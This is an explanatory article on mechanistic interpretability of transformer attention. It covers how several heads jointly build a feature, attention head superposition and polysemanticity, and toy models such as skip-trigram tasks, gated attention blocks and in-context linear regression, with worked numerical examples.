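# Features Built by Several Attention Heads, and How to Separate the Heads' Contributions

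## How attention heads add up to a feature

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Two kinds of layers take turns updating these vectors. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer consists of neurons and processes each token position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions through several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard example, has twelve attention layers with twelve heads each.

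A feature is a direction in the network's vectors that represents one property of the text, such as "this token is inside a question". An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so several heads can contribute to one feature. Those heads often attend to the same words in similar but not identical ways, which makes it hard to tell what each head does.

### The layer's output as a sum

Most later work describes attention in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The framework starts from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The stream begins as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to it. A component can cancel something already in the stream only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that do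 this, so a head's contribution to a feature can be negative.

Each head has one set of weights for where it attends and another for what it moves. The query and key weights form the QK circuit. Take a destination token $t$, the position the head writes to, and a source token $s$, a position it reads from, with residual vectors $x_t$ and $x_s$. The QK circuit gives the pair a score, and a softmax turns all the scores for one destination token into positive weights that sum to one:

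$$A^h(t,s)=\text{softmax}_s\left(x_t^\top W_{QK}^h\,x_s\right)$$

These weights are the attention pattern of head $h$. The value and output weights form the OV circuit, a single matrix $W_{OV}^h$ that transforms the source vector on its way to the destination. What the whole layer adds to the residual stream at $t$ is then

$$\text{out}(t)=\sum_h\sum_{s\le t}A^h(t,s)\;W_{OV}^h\,x_s$$

This additivity follows from the architecture, so it holds regardless of training. The usual description obscures it by stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying that vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split the matrix into one block per head, which gives the same result as a sum of separate outputs. They left out biases, which can be folded into the weights, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer. Anyone computing contributions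 in a real model therefore has to use the normalised vectors for $x_s$.

The attention weights depend on the residual vectors through the softmax, so the layer as a whole is not linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of the source vectors, so it can be split exactly into contributions from each token. This analysis accounts for what a head moved, but not why it attended to those tokens.

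Now let $d$ be the direction along which one reads a feature. Its value at token $t$, before any threshold, is

$$f(t)=d\cdot\text{out}(t)=\sum_h\sum_{s\le t}A^h(t,s)\,\left(d\cdot W_{OV}^h\,x_s\right)$$

Each pair of head and source token contributes one term, so twelve heads and a hundred source tokens give 1,200 terms. Each term is an attention weight times a reading, which is how far the transformed source vector points along $d$.

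### Three heads and the word "Which"

For example, three heads might contribute to a feature that is active inside questions beginning with "Which". The figures below are invented, but researchers have measured a similar feature, also with several contributing heads, in a small language model.

| Head | Attention weight on "Which" | Reading along the feature direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
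| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 2.2 |

Each head's remaining attention goes to other tokens, whose contribution along this direction is set to zero for simplicity. Head 1 attends to "Which" twice as strongly as head 2 but contributes only a third more, because head 2's OV circuit produces a larger output along the feature direction from the same word. Attention patterns alone would therefore give the wrong proportions for the heads' contributions. Head 3 contributes under 5 per cent of the total, which might be part of the mechanism or just noise.

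The example took the direction $d$ as given, but in a trained model researchers have to find it. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes one number per dictionary entry and sets negative results to zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds the results. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many entries at once, which favours entries that capture recurring patterns. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE for every attention layer of GPT-2 Small. Most of the dictionaries had 24,576 entries, of which about twenty or fewer were active at a typical token.

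Training one SAE on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, rather than a separate SAE on each head, allows a feature built jointly by several heads to appear as a single entry. Each head has its own section of the concatenated vector, so the feature can still be split into a sum of contributions from the heads. The encoder direction is used to read a feature from the activations, and the decoder direction is used to write it back. These directions can differ, so the contributions assigned to each head can depend on which one a researcher splits. An SAE finds directions that describe the activations compactly. If three heads contribute to one of those directions, that describes their combined output but does not yet show that the network uses the three heads as a unit.

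### Four arrangements behind one total

A total of 2.2 is compatible with at least four quite different relations between the heads.

The heads may be copies that attend to the same tokens under the same conditions and write the same content. A single head with a larger output could then replace them. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for some job only because another head attends to the same token and already does it. A zero weight is therefore poor evidence that the head could not have done the job. Copies might also make the feature more reliable. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a head with several jobs attends less to "Which" whenever another token scores highly for a different job. A second head with different side jobs would seldom lose attention to "Which" at the same moment. This explanation of why a network might keep copies is a conjecture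 and would need its own evidence.

The heads may instead cover different distances or conditions. Suppose that "Which" occurs twice in the passage. Head 1 puts 0.5 of its attention on the nearer one and 0.1 on the farther, while head 2 puts 0.15 on each. If both occurrences give the same readings as before, the contributions are still 1.2 and 0.9, and the feature's value is unchanged. But head 1 attends more at a short offset (the number of tokens between destination and source), while head 2 has greater breadth because it attends equally to both occurrences. This difference would not appear in a text with only one "Which". A difference in conditions can also fail to appear in some texts. Kissane and colleagues found such a difference between two induction heads in GPT-2 Small. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and one of these two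 works mainly after a longer repeated passage.

A third possibility is that heads have similar attention patterns but write different content, since a head can write along many directions besides the feature's. Suppose head 1 writes 2 along the question feature and nothing else, while head 2 writes 3 along the question feature and 4 along a perpendicular direction that marks the start of a sentence. The two heads look similar if we measure only the question feature, but most of head 2's output is along the sentence-start direction, and a later layer may depend on that part.

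Last, the heads may make sense only together. For example, one head might add 1 to the feature when it attends to "Which" or a semicolon, and another might add 1 when it attends to "Which" or a closing bracket. Someone who studied either head alone would see it respond to two unrelated tokens. But only "Which" brings the total to 2, so a later component with a threshold of 1.5 responds only to "Which".

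Ordinary cooperation between heads is easy to mistake for this last case. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a two-head model in which one head makes a prediction and the other cancels it whenever the source token is the wrong one. The researchers who found that algorithm judged it to be a higher-level feature built from simpler ones, because the two heads had clearly separate tasks, predicting and cancelling, each of which is intelligible.

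The sum alone is not enough to distinguish these four relations. That requires following the heads over many texts, comparing everything they write, and testing what happens without them.

That last kind of test is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with something uninformative and see what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input, and the choice affects the result. Zeroing head 2 in the "Which" example lowers the feature from 2.2 to 1.3. If head 2 contributes 0.2 on average over ordinary text, replacing its output with that average leaves 1.5, so the measured effect shrinks from 0.9 to 0.7. Kissane and colleagues note that some researchers think zero is too harsh a baseline and prefer the alternatives. Within the layer, removing a head subtracts exactly its own term, but the effects on the model's final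 predictions need not add up, because later components respond to the total rather than to each head separately.

### Superposition and polysemanticity

The idea that a behaviour might exist only across several heads came from work on neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that simple networks can represent more features than they have neurons if few features are active at once. These networks spread each feature over several neurons and work despite some interference between features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) proposed the same for heads, called it attention head superposition, and warned that studying a head alone could then be misleading.

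Attention superposition in this sense means that a layer has more attention behaviours than heads, and does so by spreading single behaviours over several heads. Polysemanticity is the reverse, where one head performs several unrelated behaviours. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that the head helps to measure the width of a line by attending from a newline to the previous newline. The head also attends from the second half of a split word to the first ("ability" to "interpret") and from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1.

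Superposition implies polysemanticity. If a layer has more behaviours than heads and spreads each behaviour over several heads, some heads must contribute to more than one behaviour. A polysemantic head need not be part of a superposition, though, because it may produce each of its behaviours alone. Heads can also share a behaviour without superposition. If two heads both produce the same behaviour and nothing else, they are redundant, and the layer gains no extra behaviours from the sharing.

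A neuron can hardly do several jobs on its own, because its output has a single direction and only the strength varies. If it is active for both academic citations and Korean text, it pushes in the same direction in both cases, and later layers need another signal to distinguish them. Other neurons normally supply that signal, and spreading features over several neurons is what superposition means. A head's output, by contrast, can vary over many dimensions, often 64 or 128. The line-width head could write "second half of a split word" along one direction and "year" along another, and a later component that reads only the year direction would pick up the years and miss the rest. Luger and colleagues therefore argue that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. They have not determined whether this is true of their own example. The head's activations for the three behaviours fall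 into separate clusters, which shows that the behaviours are distinguishable but not whether other heads contribute to them.

A polysemantic neuron needs something to disambiguate it, usually other neurons, but there are exceptions in some unusual models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a one-layer model, trained so that few neurons are active at once, in which one neuron responded to three unrelated patterns, including "it's" and "many of". No other neuron was active to tell them apart, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because the residual stream carried the missing information past the MLP layer. In a second model, where the MLP output replaced the residual stream, a neuron was weakly active for personal pronouns and strongly active for the "m" in "diplomacy", and the strength of its activation was enough to distinguish the two.

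Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic, meaning that they do at least two different things. They inspected by hand the ten SAE features most strongly tied to each of the 144 heads, and all ten were closely related for only 14 heads. They then checked one head without SAEs by ablating the heads in its layer one at a time. That head mattered most in its layer for two different tasks, copying digits seen earlier in the text and completing web addresses.

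The single check is convincing. The 90 per cent figure is less certain because it depends on what a reader counts as related, and Kissane and colleagues concede that they may have missed patterns at some levels of abstraction. A head that Luger and colleagues studied shows how that could happen. Quite different sets of features are active in it on multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogues between two speakers. They tentatively guess that it does the same general thing in every case, attending to whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant and copying it. A rater who grouped the examples by topic could easily have concluded that the head does several different jobs.

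Papers use the term "attention superposition" differently, which affects what counts as evidence for it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it both for one unit spread over many heads and for many units packed into one head. The paper's evidence includes the observations that some heads have several functions and that most heads show no interpretable pattern. Neither is enough to show superposition on the narrower definition, since a head with a many-dimensional output can have several functions on its own and look confusing for that reason. The remaining evidence is relevant to spreading. Several heads contribute to some SAE features, and about a quarter of the units the paper extracted from trained models are spread across more than one head. However, copies or specialists with overlapping ranges could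 produce the same figure.

Two groups at Anthropic, with some members in common, describe the evidence differently. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report "significant evidence of attention superposition", mainly because learned features that can draw on several heads do better than features tied to one. Writing later, in May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspect that features built by several heads exist but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. The two accounts are compatible because Luger and colleagues apply a stricter test. They require a particular behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. Even the heads that jointly work out where to break a line fail this test, since each can be interpreted by itself.

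## Small models built so that heads must share a feature

Researchers have built small models around tasks that a single head seemingly cannot do, to find out whether heads can share a feature. Because they design the task, they know in advance which behaviours the heads should contain and can check how a trained model divides them among its heads. Most of this work uses a very simple behaviour called the skip-trigram.

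### One source token, several continuations

A skip-trigram, written "A … B → X", is a rule that X comes next if the current token is B and A occurred anywhere before it. Elhage and colleagues used the term for the patterns that a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layer can learn. For example, a head follows the rule "take … into → account" by attending from "into" back to "take" and raising the logit of "account" (its raw score as a possible next token).

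Suppose the same head should also learn "take … for → granted". It attends to "take" from both "into" and "for", and writes $W_{OV}\,x_{\text{take}}$ times its attention weight. The vector $x_{\text{take}}$ cannot depend on later words, so $W_{OV}\,x_{\text{take}}$ is the same whether the current token is "into" or "for". If the head attends fully to "take" in both cases, its output is also the same. It therefore has to raise "account" and "granted" together, so "take it for account" scores as highly as "take it for granted".

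Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan called skip-trigrams of this kind "OV-incoherent" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes. They trained one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which a few chosen skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When the data contained more incompatible skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the model spread each one over at least two heads.

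*Gated Attention Blocks* (2024), by Chris Mathwin and colleagues, illustrates how two heads can hold three rules. The rules are A … B → X, A … C → Y and A … D → Z. Head 1 attends to A when the current token is B or D, and head 2 does so when it is C or D. The table below uses invented numbers. Whenever head 1 attends to A, it writes (3, −3, 2) to the logits of X, Y and Z, and whenever head 2 does, it writes (−3, 3, 2).

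| Current token | Heads attending to A | Logit of X | Logit of Y | Logit of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At token D, the model would predict Y without head 1 and X without head 2. With both heads it predicts Z, because their opposing effects on X and Y cancel and their smaller contributions to Z add up. If attention is either on or off, two heads give three combinations of active heads and three heads give seven, though the margins between the logits shrink as the number of combinations grows.

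### Predicting and cancelling

Two months later, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah returned to the task in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*. They had worked out the predict-and-cancel algorithm mentioned earlier, which lets two heads handle many OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with zero loss.

Their example uses the rules 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5. Head 0 always attends to the current token and makes the prediction that would be right if a 0 had occurred earlier, raising the logit of 4 at token 1 and the logit of 5 at token 2. If there is an earlier 0, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the negative of head 0's output. For example, if head 0 adds 5 to the logit of token 4, the total stays at 5 when there is an earlier 0 and falls to 5 − 5 = 0 when there isn't, which leaves every token equally likely, as it should be in otherwise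 random data.

The argument about "take" applies only to a head that has to get the answer from A. Here the answer comes from the current token. When 0 is present, it draws head 1's attention away from the token where that head would cancel the prediction.

This undermined the May result as an example of superposition. The experiment was supposed to create a shortage of heads by requiring more behaviours than there were heads, but adding rules does not create a shortage if two heads can serve a large number of them. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah wrote that they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. Head 0 might also be unnecessary in a full transformer, because it never reads from another token and the residual stream already carries the current token straight to the output.

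According to Anthropic, the heads in the trained models divide the skip-trigrams between them, whereas in the algorithm one head predicts and the other cancels. Presumably each trained head predicts for its own subset and cancels for the other's. Someone who didn't know the algorithm would see two heads contributing to many skip-trigrams, sometimes with opposite signs, and could easily mistake this for compression.

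### Two source tokens and one answer

In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe tried a different way of making heads depend on each other. The destination token in their task is always the same, so the OV circuit does not need information about it. The right answer depends on two source tokens, but a head that attends to one of them does not directly read the other.

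The inputs are sequences of integers from 0 to 11. Some are pure noise, with the context and the next token drawn at random from 5 to 11. The others end in 0 and contain exactly two signal tokens from 1 to 4, which may be equal. Each of the ten unordered pairs of signal tokens has its own arbitrary answer. For example, a sequence that contains 1 and 4 and ends in 0 continues with 3, and one that contains 3 twice and ends in 0 continues with 7.

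Greenspan and Wynroe trained a one-layer model with two heads of five dimensions each, and it solved the task perfectly. Each head attends almost entirely to one signal token, which it selects by a fixed ranking. Head 0 attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. Head 1 uses the reverse ranking, so the heads attend to different signal tokens whenever the two tokens differ.

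A head that attends to a token raises the answers for pairs containing that token, except pairs that its ranking rules out. If head 0 attends to 3, the sequence cannot contain a 2, because the head would have attended to the 2 instead. It therefore raises the answers for (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4), but not for (2, 3). Suppose the sequence is 7, 4, 10, 3, 0, so that head 0 attends to 3 and head 1 attends to 4. If we idealise every positive contribution as 1 and everything else as 0, the logits are as follows.

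| Answer for the pair | Head 0, attending to 3 | Head 1, attending to 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any other pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each head leaves three answers tied, and only the correct one gets support from both.

When the two signal tokens differ, as with 3 and 4, this would work even without the exclusions, because only one pair contains both tokens. The exclusions matter when a token is repeated. With 3 and 3, both heads attend to a 3, and without exclusions they would raise the same four answers equally. With the exclusions, head 0 raises the answers for 1 and 3, 3 and 3, and 3 and 4, while head 1 raises those for 2 and 3 and for 3 and 3. The answer for 3 and 3 is the only one that both heads raise.

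Here, averaging attention over many texts would hide the difference between the heads. Both attend from 0 to the same four tokens, and they differ only when two different signal tokens compete for attention. A head's output also depends on how it ranks the tokens, because it attends to a low-ranked token only when no higher-ranked one is present. Greenspan and Wynroe suggested looking for pairs of heads with reversed rankings in real language models, where they would expect the pattern to be much messier.

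However, Greenspan and Wynroe also found that a single head could solve the task if it had at least four dimensions, and a reader explained how in the comments. The head spreads its attention evenly over the signal tokens. For each token, it adds 3 to the answer for that token repeated and 2 to the answer for every other pair containing it, scaled by the attention on that token. When the tokens are 3 and 4, each gets half the attention, so the right answer gets 2, the answers for (3, 3) and (4, 4) get 1.5, and the rest get at most 1. When both tokens are 3, the right answer gets 3 and the next best get 2.

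The reader's broader objection was that a task spread over two heads is not yet superposition, which requires more behaviours than there is room for. On this view, each of Greenspan and Wynroe's heads represents something like half a feature. One of the two researchers replied in the comments, accepted that distribution and interference are not enough, and was less impressed by the work in retrospect. The reply also pointed out that two heads with only one dimension each still solve the task perfectly, and heads that narrow cannot use the single-head solution. Training led to the reversed rankings even when the heads had room for the simple solution. So the model is a good example of heads whose outputs have to be read together, but a weak example of heads that are forced to share.

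### Five features in two heads

In January 2024 Jermyn, Olah and Conerly published a model for Anthropic that avoids the problem of choosing the right unit. They specified five "attentional features" directly, each with its own attention pattern and OV map, instead of setting a task and then asking which behaviours it requires. They then trained a model to fit all five features into two heads.

For every sample they generated random residual vectors and five random attention patterns. The five OV maps were random too but stayed the same throughout. Both the patterns and the maps were highly sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero. If $X$ holds the residual vectors, one token per row, and feature $i$ has the pattern $A^i$ and the OV map $W^i$, the target is

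$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5}A^i X W^i\Big)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The model receives the five patterns and learns a matrix with two rows and five columns that mixes them into two. The same matrix mixes the five OV maps into two. The two resulting heads then act on $X$, their outputs are summed, and a ReLU follows.

A little algebra shows what the model has to trade off. Let $m_i$ be the column of the mixing matrix that belongs to feature $i$, which is a point in the plane. Multiplying out the two mixed heads gives

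$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(m_i\cdot m_k)\,A^i X W^k\Big)$$

The terms with $i=k$ are the five features, and they have full strength if each $m_i$ has length 1. The other twenty terms pair one feature's attention pattern with another feature's OV map. These terms would vanish if all five points lay in perpendicular directions, but a plane can hold at most two mutually perpendicular directions. If the points formed a regular pentagon, $m_i\cdot m_k$ would be 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. The model can therefore represent two features cleanly or more of them with interference.

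Jermyn, Olah and Conerly plotted the five columns and found a geometry they called strongly reminiscent of the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where features in simple networks often formed regular shapes. They also found that the OV maps had to be sparse, since they tended to see no signs of superposition with dense maps.

The formula suggests why. Sparse attention patterns mean that a feature is rarely active at a given pair of tokens. But whenever feature $i$ is active, the mixed heads also apply the other four OV maps to the tokens it attends to. If those maps are sparse, the errors fall on a few output dimensions, and the ReLU removes the ones that end up below zero. If the maps are dense, every active feature adds errors to the whole output, and it may be better to drop some features.

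Of these constructed models, this one best fits the definition of attention superposition, and He and colleagues cite it as a direct demonstration. It is still quite far from a real attention layer. It has no QK circuit or softmax, so its mixed patterns can contain negative weights, which a pentagon would require but real heads cannot produce. Real attention layers also lack a ReLU directly after the sum, although a later MLP layer might play that role. The experiment packed five known features into two heads but did not test whether anyone could recover them from the mixture. Multi-token transcoders, which researchers train on real models, mix attention patterns in the same way.

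### Undoing the sharing with gated attention blocks

Mathwin and colleagues worked on the reverse problem of replacing heads that share skip-trigrams with heads that each hold one. *Gated Attention Blocks* describes a replacement attention layer with twice as many heads as the original, trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

The replacement computes attention patterns in the usual way and adds a gate to each head. A small set of extra weights turns the destination token's residual vector into a query gate $q^h_t$ and the source token's into a key gate $k^h_s$. In the experiments, each of these was a single number. The gate for a pair of tokens is their product, clamped to lie between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the attention weight:

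$$g^h(t,s)=\text{clamp}\big(q^h_t\cdot k^h_s,\;0,\;1\big)$$

A gate of zero blocks the head for that pair, whatever its attention pattern. The training loss is the squared error in reproducing the original layer's outputs plus a penalty on the gates:

$$L=L_{\text{reconstruction}}+\alpha\sum_{t,s}\Big(\sum_h g^h(t,s)^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}$$

The penalty is calculated across heads, separately for each pair of tokens. One head with its gate fully open gives a penalty of 1, while two heads with their gates half open give about 1.6, so the penalty favours using a single head for each pair. Mathwin and colleagues normalised the value and output weights to stop the model from shrinking all the gates and enlarging the outputs to compensate.

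Mathwin and colleagues' main test used a one-layer model with four heads, trained on five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams that all begin with 0. They counted a head as encoding a skip-trigram if the right answer kept the highest logit no matter which other heads they removed. In the original model, single heads encoded four of the skip-trigrams, but the fifth, 0 … 4 → 9, needed all four heads. In the gated version with eight heads, a single head encoded each of the five. The method also worked on two smaller trained models, one with two heads and three skip-trigrams and the other with three heads and four skip-trigrams. It worked too on models whose weights they had set by hand so that heads shared a rule as in the table of X, Y and Z.

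The heads in the trained originals apparently did not share a feature in quite that way, since they did not all attend fully to the common token. Mathwin and colleagues did not investigate what the heads did instead. The removal test also checks only half of each rule. It measures whether the model predicts 9 after "0 … 4", so a head that predicted 9 after every 4, with or without a 0, would pass. The predicting head in the July algorithm is such a head. It would count as encoding every rule by itself, although the model needs the other head to determine when not to make the prediction.

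It is also unclear what separated the rules into different heads. With eight heads for five rules, an ordinary attention layer might have given each rule its own head too, and Mathwin and colleagues did not compare extensively against one, or against a gated layer trained without the penalty. They noticed informally that too small a penalty left the sharing in place and too large a penalty prevented the model from learning the rules, which suggests that the penalty matters. They did not establish that the replacement reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. A successful replacement therefore shows that the same input-output behaviour is possible without sharing, but it does not identify the units that the original model used.

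The penalty compares heads only where they attend from the same destination to the same source, so it may do nothing about heads that attend to different source tokens and combine the results, as in Greenspan and Wynroe's model. Mathwin and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested penalising other dimensions of the gates. They also agreed with a reader that the method cannot separate heads in different layers.

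The same reader described a third case, in which some sharing is unavoidable. Suppose a token carries so much information that copying it takes two heads. Three such tasks could share three heads, with heads 1 and 2 doing the first task, 2 and 3 the second, and 3 and 1 the third. Six heads could instead do the tasks in separate pairs, which would be easier to interpret. But two heads attend to the same token in either arrangement, so the penalty is the same and does not favor the separate pairs during training.

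### Possibility and prevalence

The January 2024 model makes it credible that a layer can hold more attention behaviours than it has heads, at least if the behaviours are sparse and something after the sum removes small errors. Greenspan and Wynroe's model shows that ordinary training can produce heads whose outputs are ambiguous separately but unambiguous when summed. Neither model shows how often this happens in a language model, because the researchers chose the number of behaviours, their sparsity and the number of heads.

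The small transformer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) is a slightly more natural example, since it was built to study in-context learning rather than to make heads share a feature. Its second layer has only eight heads of eight dimensions each, yet they copy the answers to skip-trigrams of 12,800 classes. The researchers suspected superposition because of this mismatch and the way the heads interact, and they noted that average attention patterns could hide such a distributed computation. They called their evidence preliminary.

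The mismatch alone is weak evidence that the larger model has too few heads, because the July 2023 algorithm fits many skip-trigrams into two heads. The larger model may instead have too few dimensions per head, with many rules squeezed into each head's eight dimensions. Greenspan and Wynroe call this "bottleneck superposition", and it can occur inside a single head.

For large language models, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives a hypothetical case of three tasks compressed into two heads. It also reports that many heads in real models often seem to do the same thing on some part of the data, but this pattern would also appear if the heads merely duplicated each other.

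## Small models trained on tasks with a known solution

For some tasks, researchers can work out a good solution on paper, then train an ordinary small transformer and compare what the task requires with how the model's heads divide the work. Training determines the units in these models, whereas Jermyn, Olah and Conerly wrote their five features into the target.

### Two heads that subtract

One such task is in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains $L$ examples of an unknown rule. Example $i$ has a list of input numbers $x_i$ and a response $y_i$, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples. It then predicts the response to a new list of inputs, the query $x_q$.

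He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained models with one attention layer and up to four heads on prompts with 40 examples of five inputs each. Whatever the number of heads, training reduced each head to two numbers. The head's QK circuit gives example $i$ the score $\omega s_i$, where $s_i=x_i\cdot x_q$ measures how similar the example is to the query. Its OV circuit multiplies the attention-weighted average of the responses by $\mu$. The prediction is the sum over heads:

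$$\hat y=\sum_h\mu_h\sum_i\text{softmax}_i(\omega_h s_i)\,y_i$$

With a single head, $\omega$ settled at about 0.52 and $\mu$ at about 1.42, so the model relies mainly on examples that resemble the query. With two heads, a positive head settled at $\omega = 0.13$ and $\mu = 3.5$, and a negative head at $\omega = -0.13$ and $\mu = -3.5$. The positive head attends slightly more to similar examples and adds their responses, while the negative head attends slightly more to dissimilar examples and subtracts theirs.

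To see why this works, take a small $\omega$, for which $e^{\omega s_i}$ is roughly $1+\omega s_i$. If $\bar s$ is the average score, the softmax weight on example $i$ is

$$\frac{1+\omega s_i}{L(1+\omega\bar s)}\approx\frac{1}{L}\big(1+\omega(s_i-\bar s)\big)$$

The negative head has the same weight with $-\omega$ in place of $\omega$. Subtracting its weight from the positive head's removes the constant $1/L$ and leaves $\frac{2\omega}{L}(s_i-\bar s)$, which is linear in the score. The terms in $\omega^2$ also cancel, so the approximation is more accurate for the difference than for either head alone. The table shows this for four examples with invented scores and $\omega=\pm0.1$.

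| Score | Positive head's weight | Negative head's weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.289 | 0.214 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.261 | −0.025 |
| −1 | 0.214 | 0.289 | −0.075 |

The differences fall in equal steps of 0.05, and two of them are negative, which no single head's attention weights can be. With the output scales included, the prediction is

$$\hat y\approx\frac{2\mu\omega}{L}\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)\,y_i$$

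This is the result of starting with all the weights of the unknown rule at zero and taking one step of gradient descent on the examples' squared error, with step size $2\mu\omega$ and the inputs shifted to average zero. He, Pan and colleagues calculated that the best step size for their settings is 0.88. Multiplying out the trained values gives a step size of 0.89.

A single head cannot reproduce this. At a small $\omega$, its output is mostly $\mu$ times the plain average of the responses, which contains almost no information about the query. A larger $\omega$ makes the average matter less, but then the weights grow exponentially with the score instead of linearly. The single-head model uses an intermediate $\omega$ and has a higher prediction error than the two-head model.

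Someone looking only at attention patterns would probably overlook the pair. With these settings, a typical weight differs from the uniform value of 1/40 by less than a third of that value, so both heads seem to attend to almost everything. Removing one head would halve the signal and also introduce an error, because the remaining head would add 3.5 times the average response. This error is typically about 0.6, while the right answers are typically about 1 in size. The heads are therefore far from redundant, although either one is easy to describe once the other is known.

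Adding heads did not improve the predictions. In one four-head model, head 2 was positive, heads 1 and 3 were negative, and the weights of head 4 shrank to nearly zero. The output scales of heads 1 and 3 summed to about −3.5, the same as the single negative head in the two-head model. Heads 1 and 3 are copies, since they attend identically and any division of the −3.5 between them gives the same prediction. One could merge them into a single head without changing the predictions, but merging either with head 2 would change them. Whether a head ends up idle seems to depend on the random starting weights and the training algorithm.

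He, Pan and colleagues also explain why training produces this arrangement. They derive an approximate formula for the loss that is accurate when the score scales are small. One term penalises the sum of all the output scales, because that sum multiplies the uninformative average response. Other terms push each head's $\omega$ and $\mu$ towards the same sign, and the heads' score scales towards the same size. The proofs concern this approximate loss, but the trained models closely match their predictions.

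The pair still appeared after several changes to the set-up. When the inputs were correlated with each other, the two QK circuits became opposite copies of a matrix that roughly undoes the correlations. He, Pan and colleagues also replaced the exponential inside the softmax with other functions. The size of $\omega$ then ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 and the size of $\mu$ from 1.7 to 3.5, but the step size, adjusted for the slope of each function, stayed between 0.88 and 1.01. So the task constrained the pair's joint effect much more tightly than it constrained either head's weights.

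### Three heads for two tasks

If a model needs two heads for one regression task, it should need four for two tasks. He, Pan and colleagues tested this with six inputs and two responses per example. The first response depends on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6, so the tasks share inputs 3 and 4.

| Heads | What training produced |
|---|---|
| 1 | One similarity measure serves both tasks, with somewhat more weight on the shared inputs |
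| 2 | One positive and one negative head serve both tasks, again with more weight on the shared inputs |
| 3 | All three heads contribute to both tasks |
| 4 | Each task has its own positive and negative head, which use only that task's inputs |

In the three-head model, head 1 is negative and head 2 is positive for both tasks, while head 3 is negative for task 1 and positive for task 2. Each head now has a score scale for every input and an output scale for every task. The numbers below are invented, but they have the signs that He, Pan and colleagues report and satisfy the conditions they found in the trained model. The units are arbitrary, with 6 as full strength.

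| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score scale for inputs 1 and 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Score scale for inputs 3 and 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score scale for inputs 5 and 6 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Output scale for task 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Output scale for task 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

We can find how strongly an input affects a task by multiplying each head's two scales and adding the results. For task 1, inputs 1 and 2 get 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, inputs 3 and 4 get 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, and inputs 5 and 6 get 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. For task 2, the same three groups get 0, 6 and 6. Each task therefore uses exactly the inputs it should. The output scales for each task add up to zero, so the average response cancels as before.

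Head 3 contrasts the inputs that belong only to task 2 with those that belong only to task 1, and does neither task itself. Without this head, inputs 5 and 6 would affect task 1 at half strength, although they are irrelevant to it, and the average response would no longer cancel.

He, Pan and colleagues call this superposition and expect it whenever there are more than two heads but fewer than two per task. It is doubtful that this counts as superposition under the narrower definition, because two tasks in three heads are not more behaviours than heads, unless one counts the positive and negative halves of each task separately. Unlike in the five-feature model, the sharing also does not depend on the tasks being rarely active, since every prompt contains both.

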